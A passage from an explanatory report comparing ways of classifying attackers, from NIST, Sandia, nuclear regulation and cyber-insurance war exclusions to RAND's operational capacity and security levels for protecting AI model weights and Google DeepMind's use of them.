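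SP 800-30, the 2012 guide to risk assessment from NIST, the American standards institute, treats an adversary's identity and capability separately. One table lists types of adversary: individuals (outsiders and several kinds of insider), groups, organisations such as competitors and suppliers, and nation states. Separate scales rate each adversary's capability, its intent and how closely it targets the organisation, from very low to very high. As with MITRE's Cyber Prep profiles, users don't have to combine the ratings into a single rank.

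NIST's scales also have numbers, but these are rough. "Moderate" capability covers 21 to 79 on a scale of 100, while "very high" covers only 96 to 100. NIST classes such numbers as semi-quantitative, meaning that their values do not carry over to other contexts, so one company's 80 can't be compared with another's.

The template for recording adversaries has a yes-or-no "In Scope" column, which makes exclusions unusually visible. But each row describes a source of attacks, and sources are easiest to enter by type. If an AI developer enters "nation state" and marks it "no", the exclusion covers everything a state might do, including sending an ordinary phishing email. To exclude only the difficult attacks, the developer would have to split the row by capability.

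### Sandia's argument against names

In *Categorizing Threat*, Duggan, Thomas and colleagues (2007) at the US Department of Energy's Sandia National Laboratories make the fullest case for leaving attackers' names out. They wanted a way for intelligence agencies to warn electricity companies about attackers. Detailed information about the most capable groups is mostly classified, so an agency often cannot tell a company that a named group has a certain ability, but it can tell the company to prepare for a Level 2 threat.

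Besides secrecy, they avoided naming attackers because names carry assumptions, from the media and from personal opinion, that make it harder to compare attackers objectively. Defenders who focus on the "threat of the day" also overlook groups that nobody is watching, and there are too many groups to catalogue individually. The same reasoning applies to public claims about AI security. If a developer excludes a particular country from its claim, neither the developer nor its readers are likely to know exactly what that country can do, so they don't know how much the exclusion narrows the claim.

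Duggan and colleagues proposed a matrix with eight levels, where level 1 is the most dangerous. H, M and L stand for high, medium and low, and "kinetic" knowledge is knowledge of physical systems.

| Level | Technical staff | Time | Access | Cyber knowledge | Kinetic knowledge | Intensity | Stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hundreds | Years to decades | H | H | H | H | H |
| 2 | Tens of tens | Years to decades | M | M | H | H | H |
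| 3 | Tens of tens | Months to years | M | H | M | H | H |
| 4 | Tens | Weeks to months | M | H | M | M | H |
| 5 | Tens | Weeks to months | M | M | M | H | M |
| 6 | Ones | Weeks to months | L | M | M | M | M |
| 7 | Tens | Months to years | L | L | L | M | M |
| 8 | Ones | Days to weeks | L | L | L | L | L |

Intensity is how far attackers will go and what they will risk, and access is their ability to place someone inside a restricted system. Duggan and colleagues don't give money its own column. They treat it as a multiplier that can strengthen other attributes, because the value of currency changes and funding is hard to translate into capability. The Defense Science Board, by contrast, described its tiers partly in dollars.

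Describing attackers by attributes instead of names does not by itself produce a good ranking. Level 2 ranks above Level 3 because of its patience and physical skills, but a Level 3 attacker knows more about computers and may well be more dangerous for weight theft over a network. Level 7 has more people and more time than Level 6, but less knowledge. Duggan and colleagues also assume that a handful of people will never have high knowledge, so no level in the matrix fits a brilliant pair of hackers.

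Duggan and colleagues used the 2007 attack on Estonia as their test case. After the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, traffic overwhelmed the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers. Estonia published a list of internet addresses behind the attacks, some of them in the Russian government. A Kremlin spokesman replied that such addresses can be faked, and Estonia could not attribute the attacks to another state. The researchers nevertheless put the attacker somewhere in Levels 1 to 3, based on how long the attacks lasted, how many targets they hit and how much coordination they seemed to need.

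But that rating assumed a single organisation. Duggan and colleagues wrote that if several groups had attacked separately, each would need its own assessment. This was a real possibility, since anonymous posts on Russian-language sites had explained to ordinary users how to join in. An analyst can infer capability from an attack without knowing the attacker's name, but has to know how many attackers there were. Common Criteria evaluators avoid this difficulty because they score an attack they can repeat instead of an unknown organisation.

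Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Team Metrics* (2008) describes how Sandia's own testers moved from adversary types such as "Foreign Intelligence" and "Organized Crime" to generic threat levels built on the same attributes.

### Agreement between evaluators

All these schemes depend on different people reading the same facts the same way. NIST calls this reproducibility, the ability of different experts to reach the same results from the same data. Duggan and colleagues based their matrix on professional judgement, not quantitative data, and checked it with an analysis of possible attack paths and a few case studies. These checks show that analysts can fit events into the matrix, but not that two analysts working independently would choose the same level.

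Sandia later proposed to look into this. Its 2012 report recommended watching novices investigate and rate cyber threats, and left a comparison between novices and experts for future studies. The report is quoted by the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, an American group that follows federal regulation. The proposal concerned Sandia's measurements rather than Common Criteria points.

Under Common Criteria, a second team can check a disputed score because laboratories have a physical product and a documented attack. The search for attacks is less uniform. According to the manual, coming across a possible flaw during other work depends on the evaluators' experience and is "not reproducible in approach". Two laboratories could therefore agree on the points for every attack they both found and still disagree about the product, because only one of them had found the lowest-scoring attack.

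## Excluding an enemy or a state by name: nuclear plants and cyber insurance

Duggan and colleagues wanted to keep attackers' names out of warnings to electricity companies. Nuclear regulation and insurance, however, have long excluded attackers by identity. Since 1967, American nuclear regulations have excused plant owners from protecting reactors against enemies of the United States. Insurers at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of insurers share large risks, began excluding war losses from shipping policies in the eighteenth century. Both kinds of exclusion have led to court cases, which show what happens when an attacker doesn't clearly fit the label.

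### Turkey Point and the enemy rule

In early 1966, Florida Power & Light asked the Atomic Energy Commission for permission to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, objected that somebody might attack them, for example by bombing them from Cuba. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), he was more worried about the years from 1970 to 2011, when he expected the reactors to be running, than about 1967. The Commission told its hearing board to leave enemy attack out of the case, and in September 1967 it made that practice a regulation, 10 CFR 50.13.

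*Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, does not require licence applicants to provide design features or other measures specifically to protect against attack or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The section was still in the code in July 2026, according to *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* in the eCFR, the code's online edition.

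This identity label is wider than "state" because it includes "other persons", and it sets no minimum skill or weaponry. Read literally, it covers a single enemy agent with bolt cutters as well as an air force. But most of the Commission's reasons concerned capability. It argued that nobody could design a reactor to withstand the full range of modern weapons, that a civilian company could not predict what an enemy would use, and that much of the relevant information was secret. Its remaining reason was that defending the country is the military's job and a burden all citizens share.

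The court upheld the rule in August 1968. It held that Congress expected a company to prove its plant secure against the company's own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever a foreign enemy might be able to launch at it in 1984. It accepted the Commission's judgement that requiring such proof for a plant's whole life would stifle civilian nuclear power, so Siegel's strongest argument, that the danger would change over the decades, counted against him.

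### The attacker a plant must resist

Ten years later the regulator, by then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), began to describe the attackers that plants do have to resist, which it calls the design basis threat. The first version covered only individuals and groups with hand-held weapons and perhaps inside information, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009).

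The current version, in the eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, is much more detailed. The attackers have military training, are willing to kill or be killed, and know which equipment to hit. They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents. They can arrive by land or water, in one group or several, and can combine the assault with a vehicle bomb. Insiders may help them by supplying information, or by disabling alarms and joining in the violence. The last item on the list is "a cyber attack", with no further description.

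This is a capability description, because it mentions no country, employer or cause. It also gives no number of attackers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps the number, the exact weapons and the size of the bombs in documents restricted to people with clearance and a need to know, so the public can see what kind of attacker a plant has to withstand but not how large an attack. In its major 2007 revision, *Design Basis Threat*, the NRC dropped the phrases "several persons" and "small group" because they were too subjective to clarify the rule.

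The secret number of attackers that plants must prepare for depends on what counts as one attack. NRC staff based it partly on the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of past attacks. Several members of the public wanted plants to prepare for about 19 attackers, the number who took part on 11 September 2001. The NRC replied that one official report had counted four separate but coordinated hijackings that day, whereas the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. Duggan and colleagues had much the same difficulty deciding what counted as one attack in Estonia.

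The NRC also had to define who counts as an insider. One member of the public asked it to count National Guard soldiers and emergency workers who might secretly be helping the attackers. The NRC declined because these people don't work for the plant and don't have unescorted access to its protected area. An attacker who infiltrated an emergency response team would still be part of the threat, but the plant would have to treat that person as an external attacker using deception.

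### Terrorists who fitted neither rule

The NRC now had one rule about attackers that plants must resist and another about enemies they could leave to the government, but it was unclear which rule covered well-equipped terrorists. In 1994, after the truck bombing of the World Trade Center, the NRC added vehicle bombs to the design basis threat. The nuclear industry objected that the enemy rule relieved plants of this duty. The NRC disagreed because it was already interpreting that rule by the attacker's weapons, even though the rule was based on the attacker's identity, and it considered vehicle barriers practical for plants to build but missile defenses impractical.

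The September 2001 attacks made the problem more pressing. Al-Qaeda was not a foreign government, but it could well be an "other person", and it had used a weapon that security guards could not stop. When the NRC proposed a new rule, some members of the public asked why an organisation like al-Qaeda did not count as an enemy of the state. Others thought the phrase was too ambiguous to justify leaving defences out. Industry representatives argued that any escalation of the design basis threat would conflict with the enemy rule.

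The NRC did not answer the question about al-Qaeda. It replied that the design basis threat (DBT) "does not focus on the identity, sponsorship, or nationality of the adversaries". An attacking force that exceeds the DBT is "beyond-DBT", whether or not it is an enemy of the state.

The NRC set the limit at attackers it can reasonably expect a private security force to defend against, so the limit depends on the defender as well as the attacker. Guards at nuclear plants generally have only the weapons available to civilians, and stopping an airliner takes military ones, so the NRC left air defence to the armed forces. It added that it could raise the limit if guards' capabilities improved. About 820 of the 919 public comments asked it to consider steel shields around reactors or something similar, but it judged that existing measures to limit the damage were enough.

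A company that set this kind of limit for itself could easily abuse it by claiming that attacks it hadn't prepared for were more than it could reasonably be expected to stop. Here a regulator with access to intelligence sets the limit, and the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate. An AI developer that writes its own exclusions doesn't face these constraints.

The NRC refused to define exactly where a plant's responsibilities end and the government's begin, because it thought doing so was neither possible nor desirable. It expected guards who faced an attack beyond the design basis threat to keep fighting, though with a "graded reduction in effectiveness". It did not require plants to stop attacks from the air, but it did require them to prepare for the fires and explosions that an aircraft might cause.

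The advocacy group Public Citizen and New York State were among those who challenged the omission of air attacks in court. In 2009 a majority of the Ninth Circuit panel sided with the NRC. It reasoned that an airliner used as a weapon is more like a missile than a truck, since no crew survives for the guards to fight. The rationale of the enemy rule therefore also applied to terrorists in aircraft, because of their weapon.

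Judge Thomas dissented on this point. Nobody disputed that the threat was credible, and studies in the record, some commissioned by the NRC, found that some plants might not withstand a commercial jet's impact. The majority said in a footnote that the regulator would no longer have the very broad freedom to ignore enemy attacks that the court in Siegel's case had allowed. Since that case, the NRC had defined threats of its own, and Congress had told it what to consider.

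Both rules could still apply to a foreign government's hackers. A plant must protect itself against cyber attacks but need not take measures specifically against an enemy's sabotage. The exemption for enemy sabotage probably excuses very little, because a measure that also stops criminals isn't specifically against enemies. The NRC's 2007 reasoning depends on whether the agency can reasonably expect a plant to resist the attack, not on which government ordered it.

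### NotPetya and the Merck ruling

Insurers faced a similar question in June 2017, when malicious software called NotPetya spread to at least 64 countries. According to the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), attackers had broken into the Ukrainian company behind M.E.Doc, a program businesses used to send tax and other financial data to Ukraine's government, and hidden back doors in its updates. Merck, an American drug company, received the updates through a server in Ukraine. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all, disrupting manufacturing, research and sales. It also harmed Russian companies, including Rosneft, the country's largest oil producer.

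Merck claimed on its property insurance. Most of its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. The insurers' consultant, Kroll, had concluded that the attackers were very likely working for Russia or on its behalf, but the two sides disagreed about this. By the time of the appeal, about $699 million of cover was at stake.

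The exclusion has two conditions, one about the act and one about the attacker. The insurers argued that any action reflecting ill will was "hostile", so the exclusion would apply to any such action with a government behind it. The appeal court rejected this in May 2023. It held that the exclusion requires military action and does not cover an attack on a civilian supplier of accounting software, whether a private person or a government instigated it. As a result, no court had to decide whether Russia was responsible.

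The judges relied on the principle that courts read insurance exclusions narrowly, and they declined to define which cyber attacks would meet the exclusion. The trial judge had also pointed out that the insurers knew states carried out cyber attacks but had kept their old wording. The law firm Kennedys argues in *What is Hostile or Warlike* that the decision was wrong because it depends on an undefined idea of "traditional" warfare and on cases from before the internet. The insurers appealed to New Jersey's Supreme Court, where the National Association of Manufacturers' *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2023) was among the filings. They settled with Merck in January 2024, before the court ruled.

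In some older cases that the judges reviewed, the attack was plainly violent and the outcome depended on who the attackers were. Insurers had to pay for a Pan American airliner that hijackers seized and blew up, because the court understood "war" to mean hostilities between governments or bodies acting as governments. In 2019 another court held that war exclusions did not apply to losses from rockets that Hamas fired from Gaza, since Hamas was not acting as a sovereign at the time. A rocket does the same damage whoever fires it, so an insurer that excludes attackers by legal status may still have to pay for the kind of loss it wanted to avoid.

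### What Lloyd's excludes

Lloyd's started to change its policies before the appeal court ruled. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) explains that an August 2022 bulletin required that, from 31 March 2023, all standalone cyber-attack policies exclude losses from state-backed attacks, unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise.

Despite the name, most of the resulting clauses don't exclude every attack by a state. The Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, a model clause that insurers can adopt, excludes cyber operations that form part of a war and retaliatory operations between specified states. It also excludes operations that have "a major detrimental impact" on a state's security, or on its functioning by disrupting an essential service. If a foreign government quietly stole one company's designs, the attack would be state-backed in the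 ordinary sense but would probably meet none of these conditions.

*State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), the Lloyd's bulletin that updated the requirements, sorts the clauses into seven types. Type 1 excludes all state-backed attacks. Type 2 excludes losses from state-backed attacks that happen in wartime or significantly impair a state. Type 3 is similar but still covers peacetime losses outside the impaired state. Type 4 added cover for wartime attacks outside the warring states, and Lloyd's has barred it since January 2025. Insurers that want to offer wartime cover have to do so explicitly, for example through a separate product.

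Turk, the chief underwriting officer at Lloyd's, concedes that not all state-backed attacks pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of losses across much of the market at once. Systemic risk can also come from other sources. Lloyd's singles out states because they may attack to disrupt other states. Its main concern is thus the size and spread of the losses. The term "state-backed" only roughly identifies the attacks that cause such losses, so most of the clauses add a test of impact.

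### Who decides that a state was responsible

Every version of the exclusion requires someone to attribute the attack. PropertyCasualty360's *Lloyd's of London to exclude state-backed cyber attacks from coverage* (2022) quotes the procedure in the original model clauses of November 2021. The main factor is whether the government of the country where the affected computers are located blames another state or those acting on its behalf. Until it does, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference, and the insurer pays nothing while attribution is pending. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) also starts with the affected government's attribution, then lets the insurer rely on a reasonable inference, and finally leaves the insurer to prove attribution with other evidence.

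The Lloyd's Market Association later revised its fourth clause to make the attribution procedure more even-handed. Under the revised clause, *LMA5567A*, both parties consider objectively reasonable evidence, which may include an official attribution by the affected government. Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents* distinguishes these "A" versions from "B" versions, which omit the attribution paragraph. The insurer bears the burden of proof under both the original fourth clause and LMA5567A.

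If Merck's policies had contained such clauses, the insurers could have inferred Russian responsibility under the 2021 wording and withheld payment until the American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. After that, the insurers would have had good evidence about the attacker, but they would still have needed to show that NotPetya was part of a war or had gravely damaged a state.

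Ukraine is the most obvious candidate for a damaged state under the revised clause. But that test doesn't apply to computers outside the damaged state, and Merck's network was global. Much of the claim could therefore have depended on whether NotPetya was part of the fighting between Russia and Ukraine. Who employed the attackers is relevant to that question but doesn't settle it.

The impact test is also uncertain. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* asks how long a state's functions must remain impaired before the exclusion applies, and notes that such questions have not been tested yet. On attribution, King & Wood Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber attack insurance exclusions* warns that politics can influence what governments announce, and that attackers can hide their origins or imitate others.

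An AI developer that excludes state actors from a claim about its weights has the same attribution problem, without a contract to resolve it. For the exclusion to be usable after a theft, the developer would have to state in advance whose attribution counts, what evidence is sufficient, who has to supply it, and what outsiders should conclude about the claim while attribution is unsettled.

### Ten relations between a government and an attack

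Even complete evidence about who carried out an attack would not settle whether it was state-backed, because governments can be involved in many ways. In *Beyond Attribution* (2012), Jason Healey, then at the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, set out a "spectrum of state responsibility" with ten categories, ranging from governments that help stop an attack to those that take part in it.

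| Healey's category | What the government does |
|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates but is unable to stop it |
| State-ignored | Knows about the attack but is unwilling to act |
| State-encouraged | Encourages private attackers as a matter of policy |
| State-shaped | Gives private attackers some support |
| State-coordinated | Coordinates private attackers, for instance by suggesting details of the operation |
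| State-ordered | Directs proxies to attack on its behalf |
| State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of members of its own cyber forces, who carry out the attack |
| State-executed | Attacks with cyber forces under its direct control |
| State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and proxies together |

Healey wanted officials to spend less effort on tracing individual hackers and more on deciding which government to hold responsible. The broad range suits that purpose because a diplomat can reasonably put pressure on a government that ignores attacks from its territory. An insurer or a developer, however, has to decide whether each case within that range falls under an exclusion.

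The insurers' wording seems to exclude only attacks fairly far down the table. Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022) quotes the original definition of a cyber operation, which covers the use of a computer system "by or on behalf of" a state. This plainly includes attacks that a state orders or executes, and perhaps some that it coordinates. The revised attribution paragraph refers to those acting at a state's "direction or under its control", which makes it harder to include attackers who receive only money or suggestions. Rogue officers are hard to classify under either wording, since they work for the state but nobody told them to attack. A casual reader could well take "state-backed" to include attacks that a state only encouraged or shaped.

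Healey's table does not measure attackers' skill. If a developer excluded only the last four categories, its security claim would have to cover a highly capable gang ignored by its own government, but not a small country's weaker cyber unit.

### Why insurers and operators use these labels

There are good reasons to exclude wars and foreign enemies. Insurers set premiums largely from past losses, which are a poor guide to the next war. In an earlier case that the Merck judges quoted, a New Jersey court explained that war exclusions remove liability where it is "impossible to evaluate the risks". A large attack by a state could also harm so many policyholders at once that premiums from the rest would not cover the claims. A government can spread such losses across all its taxpayers, and it has armed forces and intelligence services to prevent them. The Atomic Energy Commission reasoned similarly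 about reactors.

These arguments are about who should bear a loss or a duty. An identity label suits them because protecting people from foreign governments is specifically their own government's responsibility. Like the Defense Science Board's reasons for naming countries, they give less support to identity labels in a security claim. Insurers can also wait for investigators before deciding whether an exclusion applies, but a developer has to choose its defences before it knows who will attack.

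The argument about duties still partly holds for AI developers, because no company can expel foreign spies. Some developers, including Anthropic, exclude state programmes from their claims. The NRC respected a similar limit by considering what a private guard force could reasonably handle, without asking who the attackers were. A developer could likewise exclude attacks that only a government has the legal powers or intelligence to stop.

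## RAND's five operational capacity levels for AI weight security

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* classifies attacks using a scheme designed for AI companies, unlike the schemes described so far. By then, several AI developers had published policies promising stronger security for more dangerous models, often in terms of the attackers each model should withstand, but they had not set out concretely how they would provide it. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and developed two matching scales. Operational capacity levels OC1 to OC5 describe attacks, and security levels SL1 to SL5 describe protection against them.

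### The five definitions

| Level and title | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure; no prior access to the target |
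| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure; no prior access. Insiders also belong here, with far fewer resources but significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in fields such as cybersecurity, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
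| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people in such fields, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades, plus the same state resources |

Each definition sets a rough upper limit on capability. An operation fits within OC3 if it is no more capable than ten experienced professionals with those resources, so three exceptional hackers who can match the ten also fit. Thirty professionals with $3 million exceed the limit and count as OC4, although they are much weaker than a hundred people who can intercept a country's communications. A developer's claim to withstand OC3 does not cover those thirty professionals.

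RAND's scale uses the same quantities at every level, whereas the Defense Science Board's tiers change criterion along the way. The steps between RAND's levels are uneven, however, with the maximum budget growing tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5.

The budget covers only what attackers spend on the specific operation. Tools and informants they already have count as infrastructure or access. This separation matters because states reuse their tools. RAND warns against judging a system's security by the full cost of breaking in, such as the $500,000 that an exploit for the Chrome browser might cost to buy or develop. If an intelligence agency pays that sum once and uses the exploit in 20 operations, the average cost is $25,000 per operation. The twentieth operation costs almost nothing extra, though the target might discover the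 exploit and Google might then fix the flaw.

### Operations rather than actors

RAND classifies operations, so the same people can appear at several levels. Experienced hackers who use known exploits against thousands of targets are at OC1. A capable group making a low-priority attempt is at OC2, and may reach OC3 when it focuses on one target for months. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only their handful of top priorities reach OC5. A claim that covers OC4 and excludes OC5 therefore covers most of what a hostile intelligence service does, but is less reassuring if the weights are among that service's top priorities.

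The titles in the table are only examples, and RAND states that the definition following each title "supersedes" it. A criminal syndicate that assembled a hundred specialists and could match a state's resources would be at OC4, even though the OC3 title names crime syndicates. A small country's cyber unit with ten people and ordinary tools would be at OC3. Faisal's explanation that the third security level keeps out crime syndicates but not skilled government hackers follows the titles, but under the definitions that level should also stop a modest government team.

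The definitions of OC4 and OC5 do refer to "state resources", but RAND specifies what these are. A proxy that receives legal cover and intercepted messages from a government has state resources, whichever of Healey's ten categories describes the relationship, but one that receives only encouragement does not.

Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers still excludes some of them by identity, because it assumes that a foreign government is trying to steal the weights secretly. RAND concedes that protecting the weights will be significantly harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. Two developers with identical defences may therefore deserve different ratings because of where they are based.

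### From attacks to security levels

RAND defines SL1 as a system that can likely thwart OC1 operations, SL2 as one that can likely thwart most OC2 operations, and so on up to SL4, whose definition also says "most". It is more cautious about SL5, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. Where a definition says "most", some operations at the matching level may succeed without contradicting the claim, and RAND doesn't say how many.

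To work out what each level requires, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. They range from exploiting unpatched software to bribing employees and breaking in with guns. A vector could make the list because RAND found a successful real-world example, because most of the experts who commented considered the attack likely to emerge, or because several experts testified to cases that were not public.

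The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each level of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent and 5 means more than 80 percent. RAND requires protection against a vector starting at the security level (SL1 to SL5) that matches the lowest attacker level with a score above 1.

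Take side-channel attacks, in which somebody infers secret data from physical traces of a computation, such as the electromagnetic signals that a machine gives off. RAND gives them these scores:

| OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The first score above 1 is at OC4, so protection starts at SL4. RAND's measures for that level include protecting the stored weights against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks on leaked signals. SL5 adds advanced measures such as deliberate noise and time delays. A company aiming for SL3 can leave out all of these measures. Social engineering (tricking people into giving access) already scores 3 at OC1, so even an SL1 company has to prepare for it.

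Ten of the 38 vectors score above 1 for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest increase is from OC2 to OC3, where bribery, extortion and physical access to sensitive systems become feasible. The report's text refers to eight vectors that are likely feasible only for OC4 or OC5, but its table contains nine. The difference may be military takeover, which scores above 1 only for OC5.

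RAND used the scores to draw up lists, which it calls benchmarks, then revised them with the experts and added general precautions. It asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL3, a well-funded, elite outside team with access to the system's design and code should test the system by attacking it. At SL4, the testers also need experience with intelligence agencies.

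A company that claims SL3 can mean either that it has implemented the measures in RAND's SL3 benchmark, which an auditor can check, or that its system can likely thwart OC3 operations, which is what the definition requires. Neither claim implies the other. RAND says its benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it expects them to need corrections.

### What a score means in practice

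The scores describe an attack on an average technology company with only SL1 protection. If a vector involves overcoming a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company had it. RAND counts an attack as a success if it directly helps the attacker to steal the weights, even if several more steps remain. Social engineering's score of 5 at OC3 therefore doesn't mean that a crime syndicate has more than an 80 percent chance of stealing a well-protected model. The scores help decide which measures a company needs, but they are a poor guide to the risk that remains once it has them.

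The scores also refer to a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises when many attackers try. Suppose ten independent attempts each have a 5 percent chance of success, which is well within the range for a score of 1. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance, the top of the same range, the chance of at least one success is about 89 percent. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

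Real attempts are seldom independent. Ten attackers who rely on the same flaw will all fail if the company has fixed it. An early failure may also alert the defenders, and attackers may learn from it what to try next. Still, the illustration weakens the rule that protection can wait until the score exceeds 1, especially at the lower levels, where there are the most attackers. "Can likely thwart OC2" describes a single operation, but a company's customers presumably want to know whether the weights will still be safe after a year of such operations.

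### Insiders at OC3

RAND put insiders and crime syndicates together in OC3 because of the cost of defence. It scores bribery 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, because a well-funded outsider can pay an insider. The SL3 benchmark is therefore the first to include an insider threat programme. It also requires that several people authorise sensitive access and that staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder.

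For each vector, the OC3 score represents whichever member of the group is best at it, so the column describes a composite attacker that may not exist, with a syndicate's exploits and an employee's access. This is cautious, and RAND's benchmark combines the measures needed against both kinds of attacker. But the scheme has no level for a company that can stop the syndicates but not its own staff. Claiming SL2 would understate that company's defences against outsiders, while claiming SL3 would overstate its defences against insiders.

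Each level includes the capacities of those below it, so an OC4 operation can realistically combine a state's resources with a senior researcher's help. A developer that claims SL4 but excludes insiders has left out attackers that SL4 is supposed to cover.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. RAND found that their scores varied little for ordinary digital attacks but widely for spying, physical break-ins and tampering with suppliers. Opinions on side-channel attacks were particularly mixed, so the 2 and 3 in the example above are among the less certain scores. The table gives one number for each combination of vector and level, so a reader can't tell whether the experts all accepted a 3 or were split between 1 and 5.

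Experts also disagreed about defence. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that the number of people authorised to access the weights had to fall to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impossible. They also disagreed about limits on how fast data can leave systems that hold the weights. Because these disputes are about what SL4 and SL5 consist of, and remain unresolved, a claim to have reached either level relies on one side being right.

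RAND thinks its scores may well be too low. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and capable attackers presumably have methods that none of the experts had heard of. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

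### The 2026 extension to algorithmic insights

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the five OC levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. A thief who learns how a company trains its models can build more of them, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. The researchers consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They list 44 attack vectors, including six specific to insights, such as looking over a researcher's shoulder and drawing out secrets in conversation.

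The experts considered several vectors feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords and other credentials, badly configured systems, former employees, social engineering and tampering with open-source software. These work mostly because the defender makes mistakes, so the attacker needs little skill. Weights that run to terabytes get some protection from their size, but an important technique may fit into a few sentences, and workshop participants pointed out that it could leak through a casual conversation at a party.

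The 2024 experts gave a score of 1 at OC1 to attacks through code that a company incorporates into its own. In 2026, attacks on the software supply chain scored highly at every level. Better tools and the different asset may each explain part of the gap. The methods also differed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report collecting yes-or-no judgements and converting them to a five-point scale, so a high score seems to reflect agreement among experts at least as much as a probability of success. The two sets of scores are therefore poor evidence of a trend.

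The extension has also made a security level ambiguous unless it specifies weights or insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) from insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), and suggest that a company might reasonably choose WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. If that company said "we are at level 4", the claim would be true of its weights, but an OC3 group could still steal its training methods. Few companies are likely to pair WSL5 with ISL5, since the benchmark for ISL5 includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

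### Google DeepMind's levels

AI developers have used RAND's scale mainly to say how much security a model should have once it reaches a given capability. (Drafters of the EU's code of practice for AI developers also used it for a time, before removing it.) In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, the company recommends these levels:

| What the model can do | Recommended level |
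|---|---|
| Help actors with low to medium resources with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks, adding to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Help with high-impact cyber attacks, adding to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding to expected harm on a severe scale (exploratory) | 2+ |
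| Speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate | 3 |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | 4 |

The company's own addition, "2+", consists of SL2 plus measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as a higher standard for misuse risks than the previous version set.

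Those two groups make up most of RAND's examples for OC3, yet Google DeepMind reserves "level 3" for something stricter. The term "non-state" also classifies attackers by identity, whereas RAND defined its levels by capability. Ten government hackers with the same skills and tools as ten criminals would pose much the same problem, but the stated goal covers only the criminals. The measures would probably work against both. They include background checks, isolated environments for untrusted data, and tests that imitate advanced persistent threats, which are skilled intruders who stay hidden for long periods.

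Google DeepMind argues for stopping at 2+ for CBRN weapons because the actors whom such a model would help most have low to medium resources, so they are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of OC3 groups. This is a sensible use of a capability scale, but it assumes that whoever steals the weights also uses them. A more capable group could steal the weights and then sell or publish them, so that someone seeking to make a weapon could get them without breaking in. The company does mention leaks as a serious danger in the same entry.

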